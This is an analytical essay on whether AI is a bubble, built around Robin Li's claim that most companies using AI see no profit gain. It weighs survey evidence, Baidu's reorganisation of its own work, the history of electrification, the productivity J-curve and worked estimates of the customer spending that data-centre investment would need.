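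The third survey makes chance a somewhat less convincing explanation. Li Xuenan and Wang Xiaolong, two of the school's researchers, wrote about it in *AI投入扩大，正反馈却在下降* ("AI investment grows, but positive feedback declines", 2026), which Caixin published six days before the summit. They found that investment was still growing slowly, with large companies ahead, and that more companies were using AI for management decisions, customer service and innovation.

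The best sign that users benefit from AI is that they keep paying for it. In the second quarter, 92.5% of users planned to spend on AI again in the third. Among large companies that were investing, the share investing 1 million to 5 million yuan more than doubled, from 17.0% to 38.5%. A company that follows a first purchase with a much bigger project presumably saw some benefit from that purchase, though its managers could still be wrong about what the project will earn.

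Official figures give a different picture of how many manufacturers use AI. *放大“人工智能+制造”加速器作用* (2026), a commentary from the state newspaper Economic Daily, reports that more than a third of larger manufacturers have adopted AI in "key scenarios". The business school's figure covers a much broader group of companies, including mines and power companies. It is hard to know how much of the gap this difference explains, since the commentary doesn't define a key scenario. Neither figure measures profit. In the business school's survey, 77.2% of the companies without AI thought it didn't suit their business, so the question of returns has not yet come up for most of Chinese industry.

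### The claim that 95% of AI projects fail

The best-known figure in this debate, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, is also one of the weakest. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a summer 2025 report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). News reports soon changed it to a claim that 95% of pilot projects fail.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 answers from senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public descriptions of AI projects. They did not examine company accounts. People who attend an AI session at a conference are not a random sample of managers, and companies rarely publish the full costs and benefits of a project.

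The 95% comes from the figures for AI tools built for a specific task. About 60% of organisations had looked at such tools, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. So the 95% includes the 40% that never looked at a tool and another 40% that looked but did not try one. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%, which is high but not unusual for new software.

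The same report found that many more organisations, about 40%, had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use. The researchers had more trouble finding an effect on profit from these chatbots, partly because the benefit is spread over many small tasks. Several critics, including Paul Roetzer, founder of the Marketing AI Institute, objected to the small sample and the narrow definition of success. Under that definition, a company that used AI to answer customers faster, or to keep customers it would otherwise have lost, could easily count as having no return.

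NANDA also had an interest in the result. The project develops technical standards for AI agents, and the report recommended agents that learn from use as the solution. PwC's larger survey also found that most companies had not earned a return in 2025, but the share with neither higher revenue nor lower costs was 56%, far below the NANDA report's 95%. PwC's figure is the better support for Li's claim.

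### Accounts, working hours and payrolls

Surveys record what people believe. Other researchers have looked for an effect of AI in company accounts, where the figures are more reliable but any effect is harder to separate from other factors.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares AI adoption with revenue per employee at large American listed companies from 2016 to 2025. Companies that had adopted AI more deeply did not consistently earn more per employee. According to the study, the gains may not have arrived yet, or companies with less productive staff may be keener to adopt AI, which would hide a real benefit. Much of the period also came before ChatGPT, so the comparison only weakly supports Li's warning.

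A few studies support the opposite view. In *人工智能与企业价值链重构的理论机制和实证检验* (2026), Yao Shujie and Hong Tao found that AI significantly improved companies' positions in their value chains, which roughly means that they moved from simpler to more profitable work. Lower costs and higher efficiency were among the reasons. The effect was larger in manufacturing and in highly competitive industries. This is evidence that AI benefits individual companies, though moving up a value chain is not the same as earning more profit.

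Payroll records can show whether the time workers save with AI lowers employers' wage bills. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, two economists, combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but neither their earnings nor their hours changed noticeably. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, found similar results in studies that combine surveys with official records. If hours and pay stay the same, so does the employer's wage bill, and the saved time can raise profit only if workers use it to produce something customers will pay for.

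The same review describes one important exception, an American payroll study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13%, relative to other workers, in the jobs most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, the researchers put the gap at 19%. Some employers may therefore be saving money by hiring fewer beginners. These savings build up slowly, and a chief executive might not count them as a return on AI.

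### Who has measured a gain

The evidence is much better for single tasks than for whole companies. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained about twice as much. The company's system recorded the problems solved, so the result does not rely on anyone's estimate of the gain.

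People's own estimates of the time they save deserve more caution. In an experiment in early 2025, the research group METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI on some of their tasks but not on others. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they used it. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is no guide to their effect now, but the experiment shows that even experts can be far off when they estimate how much time AI saves them.

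Some companies report large gains from AI. In PwC's survey, 12% had both higher revenue and lower costs from AI, and 44% of these had applied it widely to their products and services, against 17% of the others. A PwC (2026) press release describes companies that have scaled AI on strong foundations as "pulling ahead". But well-run companies with money to spend are more likely both to use AI widely and to grow, so part of the difference probably has nothing to do with AI. *Proof over Promise* (2026), a World Economic Forum white paper written with the consultancy Accenture, draws its lessons from organisations selected for their success with AI, so it can show that success is possible but not how common it is.

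According to PwC's Chinese report on its 2026 study of 1,217 companies, 20% of the companies received 74% of the economic gains from AI. On those figures, the average company in that group gained more than eleven times as much as the average company outside it.

Li based his warning on what happens at most companies, but he could be right about them and still be wrong about the bubble. The firms that build data centres need enough revenue in total, no matter how many customers it comes from. If a fifth of companies gain so much from AI that they are willing to pay for all the chips, the investment can succeed even if the other four-fifths gain very little.

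### When customers keep the gain

Profit is also a flawed test because competition can take it away. Suppose many similar law firms charge 1,000 yuan to check a contract. Each contract costs a firm 900 yuan in wages, leaving a profit of 100 yuan. Then the firms get an AI tool that costs 60 yuan per contract and cuts wages to 640 yuan.

| Per contract | Before AI | One firm uses AI | All firms use AI |
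|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1,000 yuan | 1,000 yuan | 800 yuan |
| Wages | 900 yuan | 640 yuan | 640 yuan |
| AI bill | 0 yuan | 60 yuan | 60 yuan |
| Profit | 100 yuan | 300 yuan | 100 yuan |

The first firm to use the tool triples its profit. Its rivals soon buy the same tool, and one of them cuts its price to 950 yuan to win clients, so the others have to follow. The price keeps falling until it reaches 800 yuan, where each firm again makes 100 yuan per contract, the least its owners will accept.

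A firm that checks 1,000 contracts a year makes a profit of 100,000 yuan both before and after adopting the AI tool, but its revenue falls from 1 million yuan to 800,000. By Li's test, AI has failed at every firm in the market, yet each firm's clients together save 200,000 yuan a year. The tool's supplier earns 60,000 yuan from each firm.

The example also shows why revenue per employee can mislead. Each lawyer now checks about 41% more contracts, but revenue per lawyer has risen by only 12.5% because the price has fallen. Some of the gain that researchers look for in company accounts may likewise have gone to customers through lower prices.

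Firms would keep more of the gain if they had less competition, or if lower prices brought in many new clients. With 25% more contracts, for example, each firm's revenue would return to 1 million yuan and its profit would rise to 125,000. A firm might also keep its early lead if it had data or skills that its rivals couldn't buy.

Chinese industry currently looks more like the version in the table. *三季度产业经济观察* (Gan Jie, Li Xuenan and Wang Xiaolong, 2026) reports that 92.6% of companies in the Cheung Kong school's general business survey thought their domestic market was oversupplied in the third quarter of 2026. The survey's index was 66 for unit costs but only 52 for selling prices, where a figure above 50 means that increases are more common than decreases. Companies that can't pass on higher costs in full are also unlikely to keep all of a saving for long. AI may be keeping some of these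 companies' profits from falling without raising them.

### What Li's argument needs

Competition probably explains only a small part of why most companies report no gain. In the example, every law firm would tell PwC that AI had lowered its costs, but only 26% of the chief executives in the real survey said so. Most companies either have no saving yet for competitors to take away, or have one too small for the chief executive to notice. The likelier reasons are that they use AI too little or have not turned the saved time into anything they can sell. Li's advice to reorganise applies to these problems.

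Li's claim currently holds up fairly well. The surveys have different weaknesses, but they all show that only a minority of companies that use AI have a clear financial gain, probably between a third and a half. "Most" is therefore accurate, as long as it isn't taken to mean "almost all". Good evidence for the second half of 2026 is still scarce, and AI has been improving quickly, so this could change within a year.

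The argument from this claim to a bubble is weaker, because it assumes that companies will stop paying for AI if it doesn't raise their profits. If one of the law firms gave up the tool, it would go back to paying 900 yuan in wages for a contract that now sells for 800, and would lose 100 yuan on each one. It therefore has to keep paying for AI even though AI never raised its profits.

The argument depends on how the AI bill compares with what the buyer would lose without AI. For the law firms, the limit is 260 yuan per contract, the amount the tool saves in wages. If the supplier charged more, the firms would do better to check contracts by hand again. Profit growth is easier to find in a company's accounts, but it can stay at zero whether the bill is far below the limit or just below it.

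## Why Li thinks companies must reorganise to profit from AI

Li blames the missing profits largely on how companies organise their work. The Paper reports that he said this in Shenzhen when asked how small and medium-sized firms could start using AI. He said that models are already very capable, but that a company will struggle to benefit if its way of working has not adapted. He compared this with the early days of electric power, when factories had motors but nobody had yet invented the assembly line, and electricity added little to GDP.

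According to Phoenix, Li also said that organisational ability has to sit on top of the four layers. In the earlier example, the law firm has to supply this ability, because its own habits determine how much of the time saved by the contract checker turns into profit.

### The Baidu World speech

Li had made the case at greater length on 12 November, at Baidu World in Beijing. He described the smart organisation, a company that has redesigned its jobs, knowledge and workflows around AI, as the new factory for AI, which he had called the new electricity in 2016. Caijing, a business news site, published his main points as company publicity. In that text, Li describes bosses who ask why they keep spending more on tokens while revenue and profit stay flat. He answers that they have changed the motor without redesigning the factory.

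Li expects jobs to survive but to converge on two types. Builders create new things, while sellers handle the contact between people that depends on feeling and trust. He also promised three rewards to companies that reorganise:

- They can grow without hiring many more people, and run several small experiments at once instead of betting on one team.
- They can turn the know-how of their best employees into something rivals cannot copy.
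- They can find new markets, because the whole company looks for them and not just an innovation department.

Baidu has a commercial reason to give this advice, because companies that rebuild their work around AI agents will need to buy them. Caixin commented that Baidu stresses reorganisation because it is promoting its own agents and wants more users for them.

### Three principles at work

Li's first principle is to remove fixed job boundaries, so that one person can use AI to carry a task from start to finish. Baidu's cloud business used to pass each customer from sales staff who knew the customer's industry to a delivery team that installed the product, and then to back-office developers who collected feedback and improved it. According to the Yangtse Evening Post, Baidu now has "forward deployed engineers" who do all three jobs and have delivered more than 100 uses of AI in industries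 such as finance, energy and carmaking. The customer explains the problem only once, and nothing gets lost between departments.

The second principle is to record knowledge that exists only in employees' heads. ifanr, a Chinese technology site, gives as examples an experienced salesperson who drops a lead that looks good and an old engineer who knows which part to check first when a machine fails. If the engineer writes down the order of checks and the reasons for it, a new colleague or an AI agent can follow them. Baidu stores such instructions as "Skills", which any team's agents can use.

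In his published remarks, Li doesn't address an obvious problem with this principle. An engineer who hands over thirty years of know-how becomes easier to replace, and so has good reason to leave out the most valuable parts unless the company offers something in return.

The third principle is to link people and agents in a workflow whose own data improves it. Li's examples in Shenzhen were a port and a shop, according to China Youth Daily. Baidu works with Qingdao Port on agents that schedule the quay cranes and plan where each container goes on a ship. Li said they improved on conventional algorithms that were already efficient, though the newspaper gives no figure. In a shop, the loop could work as follows:

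1. An agent predicts that the shop will sell 40 cartons of milk tomorrow and orders them.
2. The shop sells 31, and the till records it.
3. The agent compares the two numbers and looks for a reason, such as rain.
4. The manager adds something the till can't record, for example that roadworks blocked the entrance.
5. The agent uses both facts in its next order.

Li sums this up as "measurable + looping = continuous evolution". The formula applies only where results can be measured. A shop learns within a day whether the order was right, but a law firm may not learn for years that its contract checker missed a clause, so it has little to feed back into the loop.

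### What Baidu changed in its own offices

Caixin described Baidu's internal attempts as "radical" in its headline from the summit. Baidu had presented many of them at the conference the week before. TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li says AI's next phase is the "intelligent organization"* (2026) gives the figures for agents and tasks in the table below. The other rows come from the Yangtse Evening Post and ifanr.

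| Part of Baidu | Change | Result, according to Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | Agents in daily use rose from about 5,000 to 37,000 in a year | Tasks completed by agents rose from 84,000 to over 1 million a week |
| Research and development | Staff and agents share records and tools | Output per head rose 40% |
| Digital humans (AI-generated presenters) | Staff work across design, coding and testing | Output per head rose 125.3%, and delivery time fell 28.8% |
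| Image recognition | A team of about 100 moves towards small groups, starting with a pilot of three people | Efficiency rose 60% to 70% |
| Self-driving data | Two people work with AI | They did in one month what ten people used to do in about three |

More than two-thirds of Baidu's non-technical staff now write code. About a dozen people built an internal assistant, dodo, which reaches over 90% of employees. The company has set up 4,300 shared workspaces for people and agents and collected more than 20,000 Skills, according to Xinhua.

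These are large changes, and the number of tasks is a better measure than the number of tokens. Each active agent completed about 17 tasks a week at the start of the year and about 27 at the end. But a task can be trivial, so the count does not measure the value of the work.

Baidu reported the biggest gains in its smallest groups. The two-person team used about a fifteenth of the labour, while output per head across research and development rose by 40%. The 40% is a better guide to what another company could expect, because companies usually try a new method where it is most likely to work and rarely present failed pilots in public. However, the 40% is Baidu's own figure, and the accounts of the conference don't explain how Baidu measured it. Baidu also published no figure for the extra revenue or profit from these changes, which is how Li judges other companies' results.

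### What happened when factories went electric

The economic historian Paul David made the comparison with electricity famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He was addressing a puzzle much like Li's. According to AcaWiki's summary, *The dynamo and the computer*, American companies had spent enormous sums on computers, yet productivity had hardly improved. David answered that electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity.

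Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, and generating stations opened in London and New York soon after. Around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, an essay written after David's death. It took about two more decades for motors to supply half of factory power, and the large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

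The layout of the old factories explains much of the wait. A steam factory had one huge engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the shafts short, and all the belts ran at the same speed. The machines that needed the most power stood closest to the shaft, even if this meant moving work back and forth across the building.

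Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts. This gained them almost nothing, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The real improvement came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them remove the heavy shafts, build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930. Electric drive used less energy, but Devine considers it more important that factories got more output from the same labour and capital.

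A steam factory that still worked was already paid for, so it often made no sense for the owner to pull it down just to save on shafts and belts. Many owners switched to electricity only when they needed a new building anyway.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Li has the main facts right. Electricity did little for output at first, and owners gained most after they redesigned their factories. The assembly line is a less accurate part of the story. Ford's moving line, started in 1913, did depend on putting machines wherever the work needed them, but the gains of the 1920s went far beyond car factories. Productivity growth sped up between the 1910s and the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main groups of American manufacturing industries. The exception was transport equipment, which includes cars and had already grown exceptionally fast in the 1910s. Li's phrase at Baidu World about redesigning the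 factory is closer to what David described.

A bigger problem is that in 1900 most factories had hardly any electric motors. If motors ran 5% of the machinery and doubled its output, total factory output would rise by only about 5%. The scarcity of motors is therefore enough to explain their small effect at that date, without considering how factories were organised. By contrast, most of the companies in the surveys of executives already use AI. The comparison with 1900 suits Chinese industry better, since few of the companies in the Cheung Kong survey used AI.

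A company can rewrite a workflow in weeks, whereas a factory owner switching to electricity had to wait for a new building. This suggests that AI will pay off much sooner than electricity did. But a motor bought in 1905 did much the same job in 1915, while Alibaba replaced its best model after three months. A company that designs its work around the weaknesses of today's model may have to redesign it next year, so some managers may have good reason to wait.

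Economists disagreed about the comparison long before Li used it. Some argued that electrification and computers had little in common, and David offered further evidence against that view in a later paper. Computers coincided with a surge in American productivity in the late 1990s, which helps David's case. But two successes are a small sample, and people remember electricity because it worked. Technologies that never pay off also start with years of disappointing results, so nobody can tell from those years alone whether a technology will succeed.

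### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the idea into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The model starts from complementary investment, the spending on training, reorganisation and new processes that a technology needs before it yields a return. Official statistics mostly leave out the value this spending creates.

1. A company adopts the technology and moves some of its staff to complementary investment.
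2. Those people now produce less for customers. Statisticians count their hours as an input but do not count the new procedures and skills as an output, so measured productivity falls below its true level.
3. The preparations later start to raise sales. Statisticians see more output from the same staff and equipment, and count all of it as higher productivity, because they never recorded the procedures and skills that help to produce it. Measured productivity now grows faster than true productivity.
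4. Once the company's investment and its stock of know-how grow at a steady pace, the two errors roughly cancel out.

On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like the letter J. In growth rates, the gap is approximately

*true growth − measured growth ≈ a × growth of hidden investment − b × growth of hidden assets*

Here *a* is the size of the hidden investment relative to output, and *b* is the share of income that the hidden assets earn. Early on, hidden investment grows quickly and the company owns few hidden assets, so the first term is larger and the statistics understate productivity growth. Later the second term is larger and the statistics overstate it.

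Suppose a law firm has ten lawyers who each check 100 contracts a year. In the first year with AI, two of them stop checking contracts and write down the firm's rules for the agents. In the second year, one lawyer keeps writing rules and the other nine check contracts faster than before.

| Year | Contracts checked | Preparation, valued in contracts | Measured output per lawyer | True output per lawyer |
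|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 800 | 200 added | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 added | 100 | 110 |
| 3 to 8 | 1,300 | 50 used up each year | 130 | 125 |

The last column counts preparation as output when the lawyers do it, then subtracts it as it goes out of date over the following six years. Without this adjustment, the firm looks 20% less productive in year 1, although its lawyers produced as much as before. From year 3 it looks 30% more productive, but the true gain is 25%.

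The firm's accounts show a similar dip. Unlike the cost of chips, a lawyer's wages for time spent writing procedures are usually deducted from profit immediately. In year 1 the firm therefore pays the same wages plus an AI bill, while its revenue is 20% lower. The firm's head would have reported higher costs and lower revenue if PwC had asked about AI that year. Li's complaint about most companies could therefore be true of firms that are doing what he recommends.

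Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the model to American data on computers and estimated that by the end of 2017, productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figures implied. They used share prices to measure the hidden investment. If investors value a company at far more than its equipment would cost, the difference probably includes know-how and better processes. That method works badly in a bubble, because it would count overpricing as know-how.

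The J-curve makes Li's optimism reasonable but can't confirm it, because a firm whose two lawyers spend the year writing useless rules has the same results in year 1 as a firm whose rules prove useful.

### A theory that fits every result

Li's explanation is difficult to refute because there is no agreed point at which a company counts as fully reorganised. An adviser can attribute any profit from AI to good organisation, and can always say that a company that hasn't profited still has some boundary to remove or some knowledge to record.

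He could make the claim testable by setting that point in advance. A large company could give the same AI tools to 40 branches, redesign the work in 20 chosen at random, and compare profits two years later. If the redesigned branches did no better, the diagnosis would be wrong, at least for that kind of work. Comparing companies that chose to reorganise with those that didn't is much less useful, because well-run companies are probably more likely to reorganise.

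Some evidence counts against a strict version of the claim. The customer support agents whom Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied got more done in their existing jobs with an AI assistant, so AI can be worth something to a company that has not reorganised.

Other evidence supports Li's view. AI models improved a lot between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, yet the share of chief executives surveyed by PwC who reported a clear gain barely changed. One would expect this result if the obstacle were how companies are organised, although half a year is a short time.

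Ren Xin, who runs a Chinese AI venture, gave a plausible reason for companies to reorganise at Baidu's conference. Middle managers collect information, pass it on and chase people for progress, and AI agents can now do much of this. A company that adds agents but keeps its hierarchy runs two systems of coordination, as Qianlong, a Beijing news site, reports. Employees write a document in minutes with AI, then wait for the same meetings and approvals as before. If a proposal takes two days to write and eight days to approve, cutting the writing to one hour saves less than a fifth of the total time.

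Few companies have fully reorganised around AI. A DoNews column cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of managers expected to redesign or build nearly half of their processes around agents within four years, but only 15% of organisations had several agents working together across departments at scale. Past reorganisations also give managers reason for caution. ifanr notes that Spotify tried independent squads and Zappos tried abolishing managers' titles, but both returned to a hierarchy. Agents may make some of that hierarchy unnecessary, but many managers will want to see this work at other companies first.

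### When the AI itself is the obstacle

AI may also not be good enough for some of the work. If an agent has to complete 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets the whole task right only 67% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it doesn't correct them. Somebody then has to check every result, because the wrong ones look like the right ones, and the checking may take most of the time the agent saved. With 99.5% accuracy per step, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, so a better model would make it more profitable to use even if the company didn't reorganise.

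If unreliable AI is the main problem, profits should rise as models improve, even at companies that have not reorganised, whereas if Li is right, the gains should go mostly to companies that have.

How much reorganising helps probably varies by industry. Yicai reported that Wang Xingxing of Unitree said the model is still one of the biggest obstacles for robots, because a robot often needs new training when it moves to a new setting. Reorganising the customer's company would not fix that. Models are much further ahead in office work, so Li's explanation is more convincing there. He partly allows for this difference, since he also tells companies to look for uses that suit AI.

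### Whether small firms can afford it

Li expects small and medium-sized firms to become more competitive once they reorganise, according to Yicai Global and Yicai's Chinese report. In some ways reorganising is easier for them, because the owner of a ten-person company already does several jobs and there are few departments to merge. Electric motors also helped small workshops, by letting them buy power from a utility instead of running a steam engine.

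But part of the cost of reorganising is the same for every firm. If a redesign costs 300,000 yuan and then saves 10,000 yuan per employee each year, a firm with ten employees recovers the cost in three years and a firm with 300 in about five weeks. The larger firm's redesign would cost more in practice, though probably not thirty times more. A small firm also has fewer sales from which an agent can learn, and may have no staff to spare for the redesign. Baidu assigned about a dozen people to its internal assistant alone, which is more than many small firms employ.

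Small firms will probably have to buy a ready-made workflow from a supplier that has spread the cost over thousands of customers. That would make it affordable, but every rival could buy it too, and competition could then erase the gain.

### How a delay can ruin the first investors

If Li is right that companies must reorganise to profit from AI, early investors could lose a lot of money even if the technology succeeds completely. Suppose an investor buys 100 yuan of chips that last five years and expects to earn 30 yuan a year from customers after running costs.

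| When customers start to pay | Total received | Investor's result |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 150 yuan | gain of 50 yuan |
| Two years late | 90 yuan | loss of 10 yuan |
| Four years late | 30 yuan | loss of 70 yuan |

Customers turn out to want the chips in all three cases. In the last two, the investor is right about the technology but still loses money, as many backers of railways and early internet companies did. Investors in electricity had more time, because a generating station could run for decades while factory owners decided whether to switch. Chips lose value much faster, so even a far shorter delay could be too long.

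At the moment customers are paying for computing, and providers have none to spare. The danger is that too many customers could reach the bottom of the J-curve together. In the law firm's first year, revenue is down, the AI bill is new and the benefits are still two years away. A manager who has to cut costs that year can cancel the AI subscription immediately, but can't get back the time the lawyers spent on preparation. If enough managers cancelled, data centre rents would fall and some owners would have to sell at a loss. The firms that kept going could then pay lower rents to the new owners, who would have bought the buildings cheaply.

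## What would make AI a bubble

Li didn't define "bubble" in Shenzhen. People use the word for at least three different situations:

- Overpriced shares: investors pay more for AI companies than any reasonable estimate of future earnings would justify.
- Excess capacity: companies own more chips and data centres than paying customers can use.
- A failed technology: AI turns out not to be useful for the work people bought it to do.

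Any one of these can happen without the others. Investors can overpay for a company whose chips are in constant use, and data centres can sit half-empty even if the technology works well.

Overpricing is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe future earnings. A standard formula gives a rough idea of what a share is worth:

*price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth)*

Suppose a company pays out all its profit, and this profit grows at the same rate forever. The company will earn $10 per share next year, and investors want a return of 10% a year. If they expect profit to grow by 6% a year, the share is worth $250. If they expect 4%, it is worth $167, a third less. Both expectations are reasonable, so a share can lose a third of its price without ever having been in a bubble.

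In October 2025, the typical AI share cost 31 times the profit expected for the next 12 months, against 19 times for the broader American index, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*. Under the formula, with a required return of 10%, profit would have to grow by 6.8% a year forever to justify 31, and by 4.7% to justify 19. No company can outgrow the whole economy forever, but a few years of very fast growth could also justify the higher price.

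### Railways and fibre-optic cable

British railway shares roughly doubled between the start of 1843 and the autumn of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their peak value by 1850. Buyers usually paid a small deposit and owed the rest on demand, so many had to find cash for half-built lines while share prices fell.

The railways carried about 30 million passengers in 1845 and 67 million in 1850. But the network grew even faster, from roughly 2,400 miles to 6,100, so passengers per mile fell by about a tenth. Some new lines competed with old ones for the same towns. Railway shares hadn't looked especially expensive at their peak compared with the dividends of the time. Investors' mistake was to expect those dividends to last once the new lines opened.

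The internet boom ended in a similar way. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than they needed, partly because people in the industry kept saying that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, when it really doubled about once a year. In 2002 only a few per cent of the long-distance fibre in the United States carried traffic. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, went bankrupt that July with $107 billion of assets. Yet the number of internet users worldwide grew from about 400 million in 2000 to a billion in 2005.

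| | Overpriced shares | Excess capacity | Failed technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Yes, though mainly with hindsight | Some, on competing lines | No |
| Internet and telecoms, around 2000 | Yes | Yes, on a huge scale | No |
| AI, November 2026 | Disputed | Not yet, since providers have sold out | No, though many users have gained little |

Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, is a useful comparison for Nvidia. It was a profitable company with real customers, but at its peak in March 2000 its shares cost well over 100 times its yearly profit. That profit almost quadrupled over the next 25 years, but the share price didn't return to its old high until December 2025. So a company's profits don't prove that its shares are worth their price. AI shares in 2025 were much cheaper than Cisco's had been, at 31 times expected profit.

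The AI boom is already enormous by historical standards. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, ranks this above the building of the railways, the power grid and the internet. But the ranking depends on the country and the period, since British railway spending peaked at about 7% of national income in 1847.

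### From users' profits to each kind of bubble

Li's condition for calling AI a bubble is that companies using it continue to earn no more than before. That is most relevant to whether the technology has failed, but it wouldn't prove failure, because competition can force companies to pass the gains from a useful tool on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

His condition leads to excess capacity only if three other things are also true. Users who get poor results must spend less on AI, or at least not spend more. Other users, including the minority of companies that gain a lot from AI, must be unable to absorb the spare computing capacity. And the companies building data centres must be unable to stop in time.

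The last of these is fairly plausible. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, have more than $4 trillion in debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Off-balance-sheet commitments include promises to lease buildings that other companies are still constructing. A hyperscaler generally has to keep these promises even if it doesn't get the customers it expected.

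To show that shares are overpriced, Li would also need to show that investors are counting on money from these users, because investors may already have allowed for slow adoption. The European Central Bank (ECB) thinks they have not allowed for much disappointment. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that markets are vulnerable if news about AI adoption disappoints. This argument is close to Li's but includes investors' expectations, which his leaves out.

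Shares could be overpriced even if Li's condition were false. Suppose every company that uses AI became richer, but cloud companies competed so hard that they could barely cover their costs. The cloud companies' shareholders would still lose money. Many Victorian manufacturers similarly gained from cheap rail transport at the expense of railway investors.

Li probably had excess capacity in mind, since he talked about spending that doubles every year and not about share prices.

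### What one year of building has to earn

How much would customers have to spend on AI to make the building worthwhile? A rough answer needs five assumptions:

- Companies spend $1 trillion on chips, buildings and power equipment in one year. This is less than the yearly average in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate.
- Everything lasts five years and is then worthless.
- Electricity, staff and repairs cost $100 billion a year.
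- Investors want a return of 10% a year.
- Half of what customers spend on AI reaches the owner of the data centre. In the earlier example it was 40 yuan out of 100, but many customers buy directly from a model developer or a cloud company, so fewer firms take a share.

The owner then needs a yearly income of

*spending × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) + running costs*

where *r* is the required return and *n* is the asset life in years. The first part is the yearly payment on a loan of the same size. With a return of 10% and a life of five years, it comes to $264 billion. Running costs bring the total to $364 billion, so customers have to spend twice that, or $728 billion a year for five years.

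| Asset life | Income the owner needs each year | Customer spending needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $502 billion | $1,004 billion |
| 5 years | $364 billion | $728 billion |
| 8 years | $287 billion | $575 billion |

Buildings last much longer than chips. If $400 billion of the trillion goes on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, and the chips last five, customers need to spend about $611 billion a year.

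Assuming that chips last three years currently looks too pessimistic. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022, and the price of renting one around Beijing rose by almost half between June and November 2026. But the chip shortage is keeping old chips valuable, and they could lose that value quickly once the shortage ends.

Current revenue is much lower than the $728 billion in the table. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had annualized revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, and the industry's sales have grown very fast since. Suppose customers worldwide now spend $200 billion a year on AI, a little over a quarter of the target. If their spending doubles every year, it passes the target in the second year. With growth of 50% it takes until the fourth year, and with 25% until the sixth, when the chips are already worthless.

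This covers only one year of building, but companies build every year. The next table shows how much customers would have to spend in the fifth year to pay for five years of data centres, assuming the assets last five years.

| Yearly growth in building | Customer spending needed in year 5 | Yearly growth needed from $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 trillion | 79% |
| 20% | $5.4 trillion | 93% |
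| 50% | $9.6 trillion | 117% |
| 100% | $22.6 trillion | 157% |

If the doubling that Li described continued, as in the last row, customers would have to spend nearly a fifth of the world's present economic output on AI, so building cannot keep doubling for anywhere near five more years. Companies could avoid a crash by slowing down gradually. But Nvidia and other suppliers would then grow much more slowly than they do now, and anyone who had paid for their shares on the assumption of continued doubling would lose money.

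The calculation probably overstates the target in one respect. Companies use some of their own AI chips to choose advertisements or rank search results, and those chips earn back their cost through sales that nobody would count as AI revenue. If a third of the chips do such work, the first target falls from $728 billion to $485 billion. But the calculation also leaves out taxes and assumes that the chips are busy from the first day, both of which make the target too low.

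### How falling prices cut both ways

The price of AI strongly affects users' profits and investors' returns, often in opposite directions. In Alibaba's own test, a task costs 58% less with its new flagship model than with the previous one. If all customers saved that much, they would have to run 2.4 times as many tasks to spend as much as before. With a model that costs one-twentieth as much per task, they would have to run 20 times as many.

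They might do so, because a lower price brings in customers who found AI too expensive. Suppose 100 law firms each have one contract to check, and using AI saves each firm 260 yuan in wages. Firms in another group, with one simpler contract each, save only 50 yuan each.

| | AI costs 60 yuan | AI costs 25 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the first group that buy | 100 | 100 |
| Total spending if the second group has 100 firms | 6,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan |
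| Total spending if the second group has 200 firms | 6,000 yuan | 7,500 yuan |

The lower price is good for every firm in the example. Suppliers take in more money only if enough firms were waiting for it.

The reason the price fell also matters to data centre owners. If better software lets the same chip do 2.4 times as many tasks, an owner can charge 58% less per task and earn as much as before, provided that customers want all those tasks. If the price falls because newer chips do the work more cheaply, owners of older chips have to match the lower price even though their own costs haven't fallen. Suppose this cuts the income from a year's worth of data centres by 30% a year. To earn 10% over five years, the owners would then need customers to spend about $1.2 trillion in the first year instead of $728 billion.

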